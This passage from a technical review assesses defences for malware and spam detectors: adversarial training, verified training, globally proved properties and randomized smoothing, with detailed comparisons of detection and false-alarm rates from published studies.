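The package study also ran its detectors on 122,398 new releases published on PyPI over 80 days in late 2024, of which 354 were known to be malicious. At a 1% FPR, the ordinary XGBoost detector caught 242 of the malicious releases and the adversarially trained one caught 246. The adversarially trained detector found six more packages with hidden code and two fewer without it. Both caught less than 70% of the malicious releases, compared with 95% on the laboratory dataset.

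That small advantage is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers tried ten proportions of altered packages and picked the best one using these same releases. Detectors trained with the other nine proportions all caught fewer malicious packages than the ordinary detector, and using every altered package cut the number to 146. A later period of 37 days gives a fairer comparison. After training on the earlier releases as well, the ordinary detector caught 167 of 216 malicious releases at a 1% FPR, and the hardened one caught 180.

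The next table shows the hardened detector's results for the later period at several thresholds.

| FPR limit | False alarms a day | Malicious releases caught, of 216 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 247 | 196 (91%) | 2% |
| 1% | 21 | 180 (83%) | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2.2 | 92 (43%) | 53% |
| 0.05% | 0.9 | 77 (36%) | 69% |

PyPI's maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to check malware alerts, and each alert takes roughly a minute. False alarms would take about 15 minutes a week at the 0.1% false-positive limit and almost two and a half hours at 1%. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 but abandoned it two years later because it raised too many false alarms.

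At the threshold that keeps the workload manageable, the detector misses more than half of the malicious releases. The true share may be higher, because a malicious release that no detector flagged and no database listed would count as benign. The 86.8% detection rate for altered packages is for a 1% FPR, so it does not apply at this threshold.

A company that checks only the packages it uses can use a much lower threshold. The researchers monitored 1,596 releases of packages used by a multinational software firm over the same 37 days, with the threshold that gave a 10% FPR across PyPI. It produced 46 false alarms, an FPR of 2.9%, perhaps because the firm relied on established packages that look less suspicious than the average upload. On PyPI, the same threshold detected 91% of malicious releases. No attack hit the firm's packages during the trial, so the detection rate for those packages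 is unknown.

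## Adversarial training of neural networks

The hardened XGBoost detector for Python packages was trained on a single set of altered packages. Neural networks can be trained more thoroughly, with a simulated attacker altering the malicious examples before each weight update to exploit the current weights.

### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's output is for an input x with label y. Adversarial training uses the worst loss that an attacker could cause instead. It chooses θ to minimise the average, over the training examples, of

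max L(θ, x′, y) over every x′ in S(x)

where S(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker can make from x within the attack budget. Researchers call this a min-max objective, because the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises.

For a malware detector, the training loop usually works like this:

1. Take a small batch of malicious and benign files.
2. For each malicious file, search S(x) for the version with the highest loss under the current weights.
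3. Replace the original with that version, still labelled malicious. Leave the benign files alone.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the batch.
5. Repeat with the next batch until the error on held-out files stops falling.

Most researchers search with projected gradient descent (PGD), a gradient attack that raises the loss in small steps and moves the input back to the nearest allowed one whenever a step exceeds the budget. If the search finds the worst case, Danskin's theorem implies that step 4 also reduces the worst-case loss. In practice the search can miss it, so a network may resist every attack used in training and still fail against a stronger one. Some later methods therefore use proven bounds instead of sampled attacks.

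In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) estimate that the repeated searches make adversarial training take eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Adversarial retraining takes less because it attacks the finished network only once, then adds the altered examples to the training data and trains again. Some researchers repeat this a few times when each altered example has to be a working file. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), each round consisted of altering 40 malicious PDF files, adding the results to about 10,000 training files and retraining the detector.

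### Why false alarms rise

A successful evasion attack moves malware into regions of feature space where the detector classifies files as benign. Training on the altered malware, labelled as malicious, moves the decision boundary into those regions, and any benign files there become false alarms.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, and one region of feature space contains 200 of the benign files and no malware. An ordinary network gives files there a score close to 0. If the attack in step 2 moves 1,000 malicious files into the region, 1,000 of the 1,200 files there are malicious, and a network that fits the data well gives them all a score of about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags the whole region, which adds two percentage points to the FPR. The effect is worse if the training data lacks the benign files that belong in the region, because there are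 then no benign examples to lower the score.

Altering only the malicious examples, as in the loop above, is one way to limit the damage. But this doesn't train the network to resist attackers who want to cause false alarms. The altered examples also all push the decision boundary towards the benign files.

Another remedy is to keep S(x) small, so that less of the altered malware lands among benign files. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) limited changes to inserting or deleting whole branches of a PDF file's object tree. Their precision figures imply that adversarial training on both kinds of change raised false alarms only from two to four among 2,698 benign files. Detection under a gradient attack that inserted one branch rose from zero to 84.6%.

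Adversarial training may not protect a network against changes that were not used in training. When Chen and colleagues trained a network on single insertions alone, its detection of files with one deleted branch fell from 98.5% to 89.3%. With no limit on the changes, a gradient attack in feature space evaded even the network trained on both insertions and deletions 99.4% of the time. That success rate overstates the danger, because none of the altered feature lists that the researchers turned back into PDFs produced a file that was both malicious and undetected.

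Finally, the operator can reset the threshold after training. In the example, any threshold above 0.83 removes the new false alarms but also lets through all 1,000 altered files and any unaltered malware that scores between 0.5 and the new threshold. An operator with a 0.1% FPR limit can flag only ten of the 10,000 benign files, so the 200 in this region have to pass however the network was trained. At a strict threshold, adversarial training can help only with altered malware in regions that contain few benign files.

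### Where the 85% and 67% figures come from

Chen and colleagues warn that adversarial training can greatly increase false alarms. They say the false-positive rate rose to 85% for a PDF detector, citing Xu and colleagues, and to 67% for an Android detector, citing Grosse and colleagues. However, the 67% figure is not a false-positive rate, and the 85% figure does not come from a neural network.

The 67% that Chen and colleagues cite as a large rise in false alarms is actually an attack success rate. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained networks on the Drebin dataset and let a simulated attacker add up to 20 features to each malicious app. The attack succeeded against one network 73% of the time. Extra training on 100 altered apps lowered that rate to 67%, a small gain in robustness.

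The six-point fall in the attack success rate may be ordinary variation between training runs, since another network in the paper with the same design and the same share of malware in training has a rate of 63%. Training on 250 altered apps instead of 100 raised the attack success rate to 79%. Grosse and colleagues give no FPR for any retrained network. They do report that distillation, a different defence that trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, raised the FPR from 4% to 6.4% in one case and left it unchanged in another.

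Chen and colleagues cite the slides of a talk by Evans (2017), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for the 85% figure. The detector was Hidost16, a random forest whose features describe the structure of a PDF file. Xu, Qi and Evans had earlier built a program, described in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, that randomly edits malicious PDFs, partly with material from benign ones, and keeps the versions that are still malicious but that the detector scores as more benign. It found evasive versions of all 500 malicious files they tried. The group then retrained Hidost16 on evasive files, attacked it again and retrained it a second time.

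After the second round, the FPR was 85% on files labelled "Genome" and 53% on benign files from Contagio, a public collection of PDFs. Evans does not define "Genome" on the slides, but it probably means the benign PDFs that supplied material for the attack. If so, the FPR was higher on the benign files that more closely resembled the altered malware, as the boundary argument predicts. The 53% is then the better estimate for other benign files, though both rates are too high for any operator to use the detector.

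The result depended heavily on which benign files went into the retraining. The first three rows of the table come from a talk by Evans (2016), *Classifiers Under Attack*, which described the experiments as still in progress. The last row comes from Evans (2017), a talk with the same title.

| Version of Hidost16 | Malicious files that evaded it | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained without new benign files | 49% | 77% |
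| Retrained with new benign files | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained with all the benign files available to the attacker | 11% | 7% |

The first three versions had an accuracy of 99.83% on the ordinary test set, which evidently contained few of the benign files that produced the 77%. The last version is the best compromise, but at a million benign files a day it would raise 70,000 false alarms. The talks don't include detection rates at a fixed FPR, so they don't show how much robustness would remain after an operator reset the threshold.

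### Error rates before and after training

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) measured both kinds of error for neural networks. The networks' input features record which of 22,761 Windows functions a program calls. The simulated attacker could add calls but not remove any, so that the program would keep working. They trained each network with the loop described above and tested it on 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign files.

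Yes-or-no features complicate the search in step 2 because they can only be 0 or 1. Two of the methods allowed fractional values during the search and rounded them at the end, using either a fixed cut-off or a random one for each feature. Two others switched features directly from 0 to 1 at each step, either several at once or one at a time. The researchers also trained a network on the attack of Grosse and colleagues.

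| Attack used in training | FPR | Malware missed, no attack | Missed under the same attack | Missed under the worst of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 8.1% | – | 99.7% |
| Fixed rounding | 9.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 99.2% |
| Random rounding | 11.8% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 35.0% |
| Several features per step | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 68.4% |
| One feature per step | 9.1% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 99.5% |
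| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 4.3% | 14.0% | 15.6% | 69.3% |

Every hardened network resisted the attack it had trained on, but only the one trained with random rounding did reasonably well against all five attacks. Random rounding also produced the most varied training data, with about four times as many distinct malicious examples as ordinary training. Switching on one feature at a time added almost no distinct examples, and the network trained that way was nearly as easy to evade as the ordinary one. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest counting distinct examples during training as an early indicator of robustness.

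The network trained with random rounding had the highest FPR, which the researchers attribute to the similarity between altered malware and benign files. But it also missed the least unaltered malware, and lowering an ordinary detector's threshold would have the same two effects. The bell-curve model offers a rough way to distinguish a changed threshold from a worse detector. In that model, an 8.2% FPR with 8.1% of malware missed means that the average scores of the two classes are d = 2.79 apart. The distance is 2.77 for the network trained with random rounding and between 2.77 and 2.83 for the other four. On unaltered files, then, all six networks separate the classes about equally well, and their FPRs differ mainly because their default thresholds differ.

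By the same estimate, raising the random-rounding network's threshold until its FPR returned to 8.2% would increase its misses from 5.7% to about 8.5% without an attack, and from 35% to about 43% under the worst attack. It would still be far more robust than the ordinary network at the same FPR. But an FPR of 8.2% is much too high for most operators. If the curves held down to an FPR of 0.1%, each network would catch less than 40% of unaltered malware. The paper reports no results at an FPR that low.

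### Training on changes that no attacker could make

PGD can alter a list of features quickly, but the altered list may not correspond to any working program. Attacks that edit real files are much slower. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, PGD took 0.002 seconds per malware example, while AIMED, which edits Windows programs without changing what they do, took 45.3 seconds. Generating 100,000 examples one after another would take about three minutes with PGD and 52 days with AIMED. The researchers therefore tested whether training on quickly generated but unrealistic examples protects a detector against realistic attacks.

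For malware, adversarial training with unrealistic attacks brought little or no benefit, and generating more examples did not help. These attacks moved files in different directions in feature space than AIMED did, and much less far, so the network never trained on anything resembling a realistic attack.

The same approach worked better on two other tasks. On a dataset of offensive tweets, an ordinary network classified only 11.6% of tweets correctly after a realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. Training on tweets with deliberately misspelled words raised this to 19.2%, while training on synonym replacements raised it to 43.2%. On network traffic from Neris, a botnet (a group of hijacked computers), an ordinary network missed every example under a realistic attack. Training with either PGD or the realistic attack raised detection under attack to 100%.

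Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that training on unrealistic adversarial examples helps when they shift inputs in the same direction as realistic ones and by about the same distance. Direction alone can't explain the results, because the directions matched about as closely for the tweets, where the protection was partial, as for Neris, where it was complete. The misspelled tweets also covered a smaller part of feature space than the tweets with synonyms.

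The perfect botnet scores also need some caution, since a detector that flagged all traffic would reach 100% too. For Neris, the area under the ROC curve hardly changed (97.5% before PGD training and 97.3% after), so that network could still tell the classes apart. But the researchers do not report the FPR at the threshold they used.

Adversarial training can protect malware detectors if the training examples come from attacks on real files. Li and colleagues describe the defence as well studied against three such attacks, which change bytes that the program never executes, replace instructions with equivalent ones, or move blocks of code elsewhere in the file. They cite two studies by Lucas and colleagues of detectors that read raw bytes, *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023) and a 2024 follow-up on reducing the training time from months to hours. More recent attacks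 alter a program's control flow, the order in which its parts run.

### Five ways to harden a detector that adapts every month

The April 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which introduced the common malware set, tested one of these newer attacks. The detector, AdvDA, turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Every month it trains on a fixed set of older files and 500 newly labelled ones. A second network is trained to distinguish the old files from the new, and AdvDA learns features that make this difficult, so that what it learned from old malware also applies to new. The researchers repeated the process for five months of 2024, testing each version on the following month's malware.

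They used two attacks. PGD had full knowledge of the network and could change every pixel by up to 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. MalGuise edited working programs, could increase their size by at most 5%, and saw only the detector's score. All five defences train on altered versions of the newly labelled files, and they differ in the attack and in the treatment of older files:

- Three use PGD. One leaves the older files unaltered, one alters them to maximise the loss, and one alters them to change the network's output as much as possible.
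- Two use MalGuise. One leaves the older malware unaltered and the other alters it too.

The researchers trained the PGD defences at both strengths, which gave eight hardened models. They set thresholds for false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The table shows averages over the five months and three thresholds, and the last column gives the computing time for each monthly update.

| Training | Attack success, PGD (8 steps) | Attack success, MalGuise | Detection, no attack | Hours |
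|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD (2 steps), new files only | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| PGD (2 steps), old files altered for loss | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD (2 steps), old files altered for output | 86.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 1.08 |
| PGD (8 steps), new files only | 79.5% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 0.71 |
| PGD (8 steps), old files altered for loss | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
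| PGD (8 steps), old files altered for output | 15.6% | 14.8% | 60.1% | 1.08 |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. PGD evaded both MalGuise-trained models every time, and the PGD-trained models were about as vulnerable to MalGuise as the undefended one. Protection also did not extend to a stronger version of the same attack. The model trained against 2-step PGD, with old files altered to increase the model's loss, had an attack success rate of 3.2% against 2 steps but 75.9% against 8 steps. Training at 8 steps fixed this weakness, but detection without an attack fell by 10 to 13 percentage points compared with no defence.

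Altering the older files was essential against PGD, where leaving them unaltered gave an attack success rate of 28.6% at 2 steps. Against MalGuise, altering them was a mistake because it lowered the attack success rate by only two percentage points, more than halved ordinary detection, and added almost 18 hours to the time needed to generate the examples. Multiplying each model's detection rate by the share of attacks that fail gives rough detection rates under MalGuise of about 61% with no defence, 66% with only the new malware altered, and 30% with both altered. The model with both altered therefore catches the least malware, even though it has the lowest attack success rate. These estimates are probably too high for all three models, because attack success rates on the common malware set tend to be low.

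PGD's 100% success rate also exaggerates the practical danger, because each pixel represents part of the program and shifting them all slightly would almost certainly break it. MalGuise does produce working files. AdvDA resisted it fairly well without any defence, although MalGuise evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time at a 1% FPR. Li and colleagues suggest that AdvDA's image network largely ignores small local changes, so the attack has little to guide its search.

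Attacks generally succeeded more often at stricter thresholds. When training and testing both used 2-step PGD and only the new files were altered in training, the attack success rate was 18% at a 2% FPR, 27% at 1% and 40% at 0.5%. However, the common malware set also changes with the threshold.

The thresholds are uncertain. Li and colleagues set them on benign files from the older data, assuming that benign software does not change over time. They do not report the FPR on the files in the monthly tests. If they split the benign files in the same proportions as the malware, about 2,000 were available for setting each threshold. At a 0.5% FPR, only ten of those files would score above the threshold, so the true rate could be from about 0.24% to 0.92% even if benign software stayed the same.

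## Neural networks trained to satisfy proved properties

Verified training offers a guarantee against a limited set of changes to a file, whereas adversarial training offers none against attacks stronger than the ones it uses. The training program calculates a bound on the damage that any allowed change could do, rather than searching for the most damaging one, and adjusts the weights to improve that bound. If the bound is good enough for a particular file, no attacker can evade the network by making allowed changes to that file.

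### Bounding the worst case

Verified training has the same min-max objective as adversarial training. Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss with a gradient attack, which can underestimate it. Verified training instead minimizes an upper bound on that loss, which may be higher than the true value.

The simplest way to get such a figure is to track the range of values each unit in the network could take. Suppose an attacker can set a feature b to 0 or 1. Two hidden units have the values h₁ = 1 + b and h₂ = b, and the malicious score is 2 + h₁ − 2h₂. The score is 3 when b is 0 and 2 when b is 1. A program that tracks only ranges puts h₁ between 1 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, which gives a lowest possible score of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the program can't prove that the detector is safe, even though the score never falls below 2.

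The bound is loose because the program ignores that both units depend on b. In their study of malicious PDF files, Chen and colleagues use symbolic interval analysis, which keeps the formulas where it can. Here it would simplify the score to 3 − b and find the correct minimum of 2. Real hidden units also replace negative values with zero. If a unit's input could be either negative or positive, the method encloses the unit's output between two straight lines. This loses some precision but never makes the detector look safer than it is.

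Each training step then works as follows:

1. For a malicious file, work out the range of each feature under the allowed changes.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the file's malicious score over all those ranges.
3. Add the loss at that bound to the ordinary loss on the unaltered file, with equal weight.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

The ordinary loss is there because training for robustness alone tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered files.

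### Estimated and verified robust accuracy

Estimated robust accuracy (ERA) is the share of test inputs that a detector still classifies correctly after a particular attack. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share for which there is a proof that no allowed change causes a mistake. The true share of robust inputs lies between the two. Stronger attacks can lower ERA toward it, and more precise proof methods can raise VRA toward it.

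ERA can be much higher than VRA. Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a detection rate of 84.6% under one-branch insertions, which is an ERA, but its VRA for the same changes was zero. When the attack could insert content in any branch, the ERA rose to 94.7%, even though every earlier evasion was still available, so the attack was certainly missing some evasions.

Both measures cover only malicious files in this study, so a network that flagged every file would have a VRA of 100%.

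### Measuring changes to a PDF file

The objects in a PDF file form a tree. The branches directly under its root, called subtrees, hold the pages, the metadata, the actions to run when the file opens, and so on. Chen and colleagues' detector uses 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular path exists in the tree. The features fall into 42 subtrees.

Chen and colleagues define the subtree distance between two files as the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ, however large those subtrees are. Copying pages from a benign document and changing the metadata each have a distance of one. They use this distance as the attack budget instead of the number of changed features because copying pages is one easy edit that can switch on up to 1,195 features, while a metadata change affects at most four.

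They use this distance to define five properties. Each requires that a malicious file stay flagged after any change of one kind:

- deleting content from one subtree
- inserting content in one subtree
- deleting content from up to two subtrees
- inserting content in up to 41 of the 42 subtrees
- inserting content anywhere.

These properties cover far more than real attackers can do. The pages subtree alone allows up to 2^1195 combinations of features, most of which would not correspond to a working malicious file. The network still has to flag all of them, along with any benign files that have the same features.

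The files came from Contagio, the public collection that Evans's group also used. The training set had 13,192 files, and the test set had 2,698 benign files and 3,416 malicious ones that the researchers could parse. The network had two hidden layers of 200 units. Proving the one-subtree insertion property takes 42 calculations per file, one for each subtree, while proving the property for insertion anywhere takes one. Training took 102 minutes for the one-subtree property and six minutes for insertion anywhere, compared with less than a minute for an ordinary network.

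### False alarms and proved robustness

The table shows the FPR and the VRA for each kind of change. The last column combines insertion in 41 subtrees and insertion anywhere, which had almost identical results.

| Model | FPR | Deletion, 1 subtree | Insertion, 1 subtree | Deletion, 2 subtrees | Insertion, 41 or 42 subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 0% | 49.8% | 0% |
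| Adversarially trained, 1 insertion or deletion | 0.15% | 98.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Ensemble that deletes one subtree at a time | 0.26% | 97.2% | 99.97% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees (100 trees) | 1.78% | 7.7% | 99.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Verified: deletion, 1 subtree | 0.33% | 99.8% | 0% | 89.4% | 0% |
| Verified: insertion, 1 subtree | 0.59% | 46.4% | 99.8% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Verified: deletion, 2 subtrees | 1.04% | 99.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% |
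| Verified: insertion, 41 subtrees | 2.30% | 18.0% | 92.2% | 9.8% | 99.9% |
| Verified: insertion anywhere | 1.93% | 62.7% | 91.9% | 6.1% | 99.2% |
| Verified: deletion and insertion, 1 subtree | 0.56% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 0% |
| Verified: the same plus insertion anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

Chen and colleagues highlight the network trained on one-subtree deletion and insertion, which averages 92.3% VRA over the first three properties with an FPR of 0.56%. The ordinary network already resists most deletions, so it averages 46.7% over the same three. The largest gain is against insertions, where VRA rises from zero to 91.9%.

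Broader properties lead to more false alarms. Extending the deletion property from one subtree to two raised the FPR from 0.33% to 1.04%, and extending the insertion property from one subtree to 41 raised it from 0.59% to 2.30%. Properties can also conflict. Training only on one-subtree insertion roughly halved the VRA for one-subtree deletion, from 90.3% to 46.4%.

Some of the figures are too low because the proofs are imprecise. The network trained on insertion anywhere has a VRA of 99.2% for that property but only 91.9% for insertion in one subtree. Since a proof for insertion anywhere also covers insertion in one subtree, the second figure should be at least 99.2%.

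Two simpler designs do well against insertions. One of them, the ensemble, deletes each subtree in turn and flags the file if an ordinary network classifies any of the resulting versions as malicious. If an attacker adds a new subtree, deleting it restores the original file, so the network still checks that file. The ensemble had a higher VRA for one-subtree insertion than the highlighted network and fewer than half as many false alarms. This argument is weaker when the attacker adds content to an existing subtree, because deleting that subtree also removes part of the original file.

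The monotone trees' malicious score can never fall when features are added. They matched verified training on insertion anywhere at a similar FPR and took about a minute to train. But they had almost no proved robustness to deletions, so verified training is most useful when a detector has to resist both insertions and deletions.

### What an eightfold rise in false alarms means

The increase from 0.07% to 0.56% represents 15 false alarms instead of two among the 2,698 benign files, so the true ratio could be far from eight. If the two rates are accurate, a service that checks a million PDF files a day, 100 of them malicious, would see the following:

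| Network | False alarms a day | Hours to check them, at five minutes each | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 700 | 58 | 12.5% |
| Verified: deletion and insertion, 1 subtree | 5,600 | 467 | 1.8% |
| Verified: the same plus insertion anywhere | 18,900 | 1,575 | 0.5% |

The service would need about 50 more analysts working eight-hour shifts if it used the highlighted network. A company that receives 2,000 PDF files a day would get about 11 false alarms a day instead of one or two, and one person could check all 11 in an hour. If the company's mail system automatically quarantined flagged files, it would also delay about 11 legitimate documents a day.

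In return, the operator gets protection only against altered files. Both networks detect 99.97% of unaltered malware, so the extra false alarms are worthwhile only if a meaningful share of attackers insert or delete content.

All these results use the networks' default thresholds. An operator could raise a verified network's threshold to reduce false alarms without losing the guarantee altogether. The proof gives a lower bound on each file's score, so the new VRA is the share of malicious files whose bound is still above the threshold. Chen and colleagues do not report this VRA, or the ordinary network's robustness when its threshold is lowered to give the same 0.56% FPR. Without at least one of these figures, it is unclear how much robustness verified training adds at a fixed FPR.

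### Attacks outside the proved properties

Real attackers don't have to stay within one subtree. Chen and colleagues therefore tested several models with an improved version of Xu and colleagues' search program, which edits real PDF files. They also tried moving malicious content into a benign document. None of the five properties covers this attack, because the proofs start from a malicious file.

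| Model | FPR | Edits needed to evade detection with every file | Detection of malware moved into a benign document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 2 | 0% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.15% | 6 | 0% |
| Ensemble | 0.26% | 7 | 0% |
| Verified: deletion and insertion, 1 subtree | 0.56% | 43 | 0% |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | search ineffective | 48.8% |
| Verified: the same plus insertion anywhere | 1.89% | search ineffective | 50.8% |

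The highlighted network made the search much harder, but the search eventually succeeded with every file. The search took between three days and two weeks for each model it defeated. Only the two models with FPRs near 2% detected any of the malware in benign documents, and their results differed by five of 250 files.

The researchers then designed attacks for the three strongest models. Moving the harmful script to another part of the file, which counts as a deletion and an insertion, cut the monotone trees' detection rate to about 30% in one step, and changing at most ten features let every file evade them. For the highlighted network, spreading the edits over more subtrees reduced the median number needed from 11 to eight. The network that also resisted insertion anywhere still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of searching, but the researchers thought a better search might defeat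 it completely.

Attacks in feature space gave a different ranking. A gradient attack with no limit on its changes eventually evaded the insertion-anywhere network on every file, but the highlighted network still detected 7.4% of files after 200,000 steps. Many of the altered feature lists did not correspond to working malware, so the tests on real files are better evidence.

### Properties that hold for every input

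VRA is measured on a test set, so a network with a VRA of 99% may do much worse on next year's malware. An attacker can also look for a starting file for which the proof fails. A global property avoids both problems because it holds for every possible input, including kinds of malware that did not exist during training.

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) enforces such properties on sets of logic rules instead of neural networks. A rule might be "if a web page uses WebAssembly and has fewer than two background tasks, add 0.8 to the score". The final score is the sum of the values from all the rules that apply. Any ensemble of decision trees can be written this way, with one rule for each leaf, but the rules don't have to form trees.

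Their training method alternates between a "booster", which improves accuracy, and a "fixer", which restores the properties:

1. The booster adds a decision tree to the model and converts it to rules.
2. An integer program, similar to the one that Kantchelian and colleagues used for attacks, searches all possible inputs for a pair that violates a property.
3. If it finds a pair, the fixer adds a constraint on the rules' values that rules out this violation.
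4. The fixer retrains the rules by gradient descent on a smoothed version of the model, subject to all the constraints so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the integer program proves that no violation exists. The booster then adds the next tree.

For example, cryptojacking pages, which secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, often run many background tasks, so more tasks should never lower a page's score. Suppose the search finds that a page with one task scores higher than an otherwise identical page with three. If rule 1 applies to the first page and rule 2 to the second, the fixer requires rule 1's value to be no greater than rule 2's. Training fails if the constraints cannot all be satisfied together, but this did not happen in the experiments.

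For Twitter spam accounts, the researchers combined five properties:

- **Monotonicity:** some features can push the score in only one direction. For instance, gaining followers never makes an account look more suspicious.
- **Stability:** changing one cheap feature, such as the number of tweets, never moves the score by more than 8.
- **High confidence:** if the model gives an account at least a 98% probability of being spam, changing any one cheap feature does not make it pass.
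- **Redundancy:** such an account also stays flagged unless the spammer changes cheap features from at least two different groups.
- **Small neighbourhood:** changing every feature by up to a tenth of its standard deviation never moves the score by more than 5.

The researchers chose the features partly based on prices in an underground forum, where they analysed 6,125 posts offering Twitter accounts. Accounts with more followers cost more. Accounts with names of up to four characters sold for an average of $1,598, compared with $298 for longer names.

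| Task | Proved properties | Detection | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam accounts | None (ordinary boosted trees) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Spam accounts | All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |
| Cryptojacking pages | None (ordinary boosted trees) | 100% | 0.3% |
| Cryptojacking pages | Four (all except redundancy) | 100% | 3.2% |
| Spam links | None (ordinary boosted trees) | 99.0% | 1.5% |
| Spam links | Stability only | 92.9% | 3.3% |
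| Spam links | High confidence only | 97.6% | 5.4% |

For spam accounts, training for the five properties lowered detection by 5.4 percentage points and raised the FPR by 0.1 points. Results were worse on the other two tasks. The FPR for cryptojacking pages rose about tenfold, from about two false alarms to 19 on about 600 benign pages. On spam links, the largest dataset, training for a single property more than doubled the FPR and reduced detection. The researchers report no model with several properties for that task. Training took a median of 29 hours for spam accounts and three days for spam links, while ordinary boosted trees took a minute.

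The protection these properties give depends on their settings. The model's score is roughly the logarithm of the odds that an account is spam, so a change of 8 could lower an account's spam probability from 98% to 2%. A stability limit of 8 is therefore a weak guarantee by itself. With a limit of 4, detection fell from 86.0% to 83.5% and the FPR rose from 2.1% to 3.1%.

Monotonicity, stability and the small neighbourhood property limit how the score changes, so they hold wherever the operator sets the threshold. The high confidence and redundancy properties only ensure that an account's probability stays at or above 50%. If an operator flags only accounts above 90% to reduce false alarms, these two properties guarantee nothing unless the program proves them again for the new threshold.

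### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify a detector without analysing its weights. The system makes many randomly altered copies of an input and classifies each with a base detector. The score is the share p of copies that the base detector flags, and the system flags the input if p is at least a threshold t. A majority vote corresponds to t = 0.5.

In the best-known version, the random change is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. If an attacker moves the input a distance r in feature space, the guarantee follows in four steps:

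1. The copies of the altered input have the same distribution as those of the original, shifted by r.
2. Of all base detectors that flag a share p of the original copies, the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the one that loses the most flags. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift.
3. Write Φ⁻¹(p) for the value that a share p of a standard normal distribution lies below. That detector flags copies up to σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input, measured in the direction of the shift. After the shift, it flags a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).
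4. The input stays flagged if this share is at least t.

Solving for r gives the certified radius, the largest change that the guarantee covers:

r = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t))

For a malicious input with p = 0.99 and σ = 1, the radius shrinks as the threshold rises:

| Threshold t | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.61 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 to cut false alarms shrinks the radius for this input by 55%. Malicious inputs with p between 0.5 and 0.9 then pass undetected even without an attack.

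### Smoothing for malware

Adding normally distributed noise to a program's bytes makes little sense, because bytes are codes rather than quantities, and inserting one shifts all those after it. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) instead deletes each byte at random with a high probability q, such as 99.5%. Its base detector is a version of MalConv trained on files with most of their bytes missing.

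Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. The chance that a random copy has lost all r of them is q^r, and such a copy is equally likely to come from the original file. The attack can therefore change the verdict on at most a share 1 − q^r of the copies. The file stays flagged if p − (1 − q^r) is at least t, which gives

r ≤ log(1 + t − p) / log q

Huang and colleagues prove that this limit also covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of the three. With q = 0.995 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers 134 bytes at t = 0.5 but only 18 at t = 0.9.

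Another system, DRSM by Saha and colleagues, splits a file into chunks, classifies each one and counts the votes. It can classify every chunk instead of a random sample, so its guarantee is certain and not just highly probable (*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, 2024).

The threshold has a similar effect here. Suppose a 2 MB file has 64 chunks of 32 KB, and the base detector flags 60 of them. If the system flags files with at least half of their chunks flagged, it still detects this one after an attacker makes 28 of the flagged chunks look benign, or appends 56 benign chunks. If the system requires 90%, it detects the file only if the attacker changes or appends no more than two chunks.

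### Can operators tune a certified detector?

The certified models in EXE-Bench can be tuned to a 1% FPR. The formulas give a guarantee at any threshold below p, and only its size changes with the threshold. Ponte and colleagues left these models at a plain majority vote because they considered such tuning impossible.

An operator can also leave the vote threshold alone and make the base detector stricter, so that it flags fewer copies. The proofs hold for any base detector, so the same formula applies to the new votes. Huang and colleagues used this method to set all their models to an FPR of 0.5%. They then tried different vote thresholds, adjusting the base detector each time to keep the FPR the same:

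| Vote threshold | Malware missed | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
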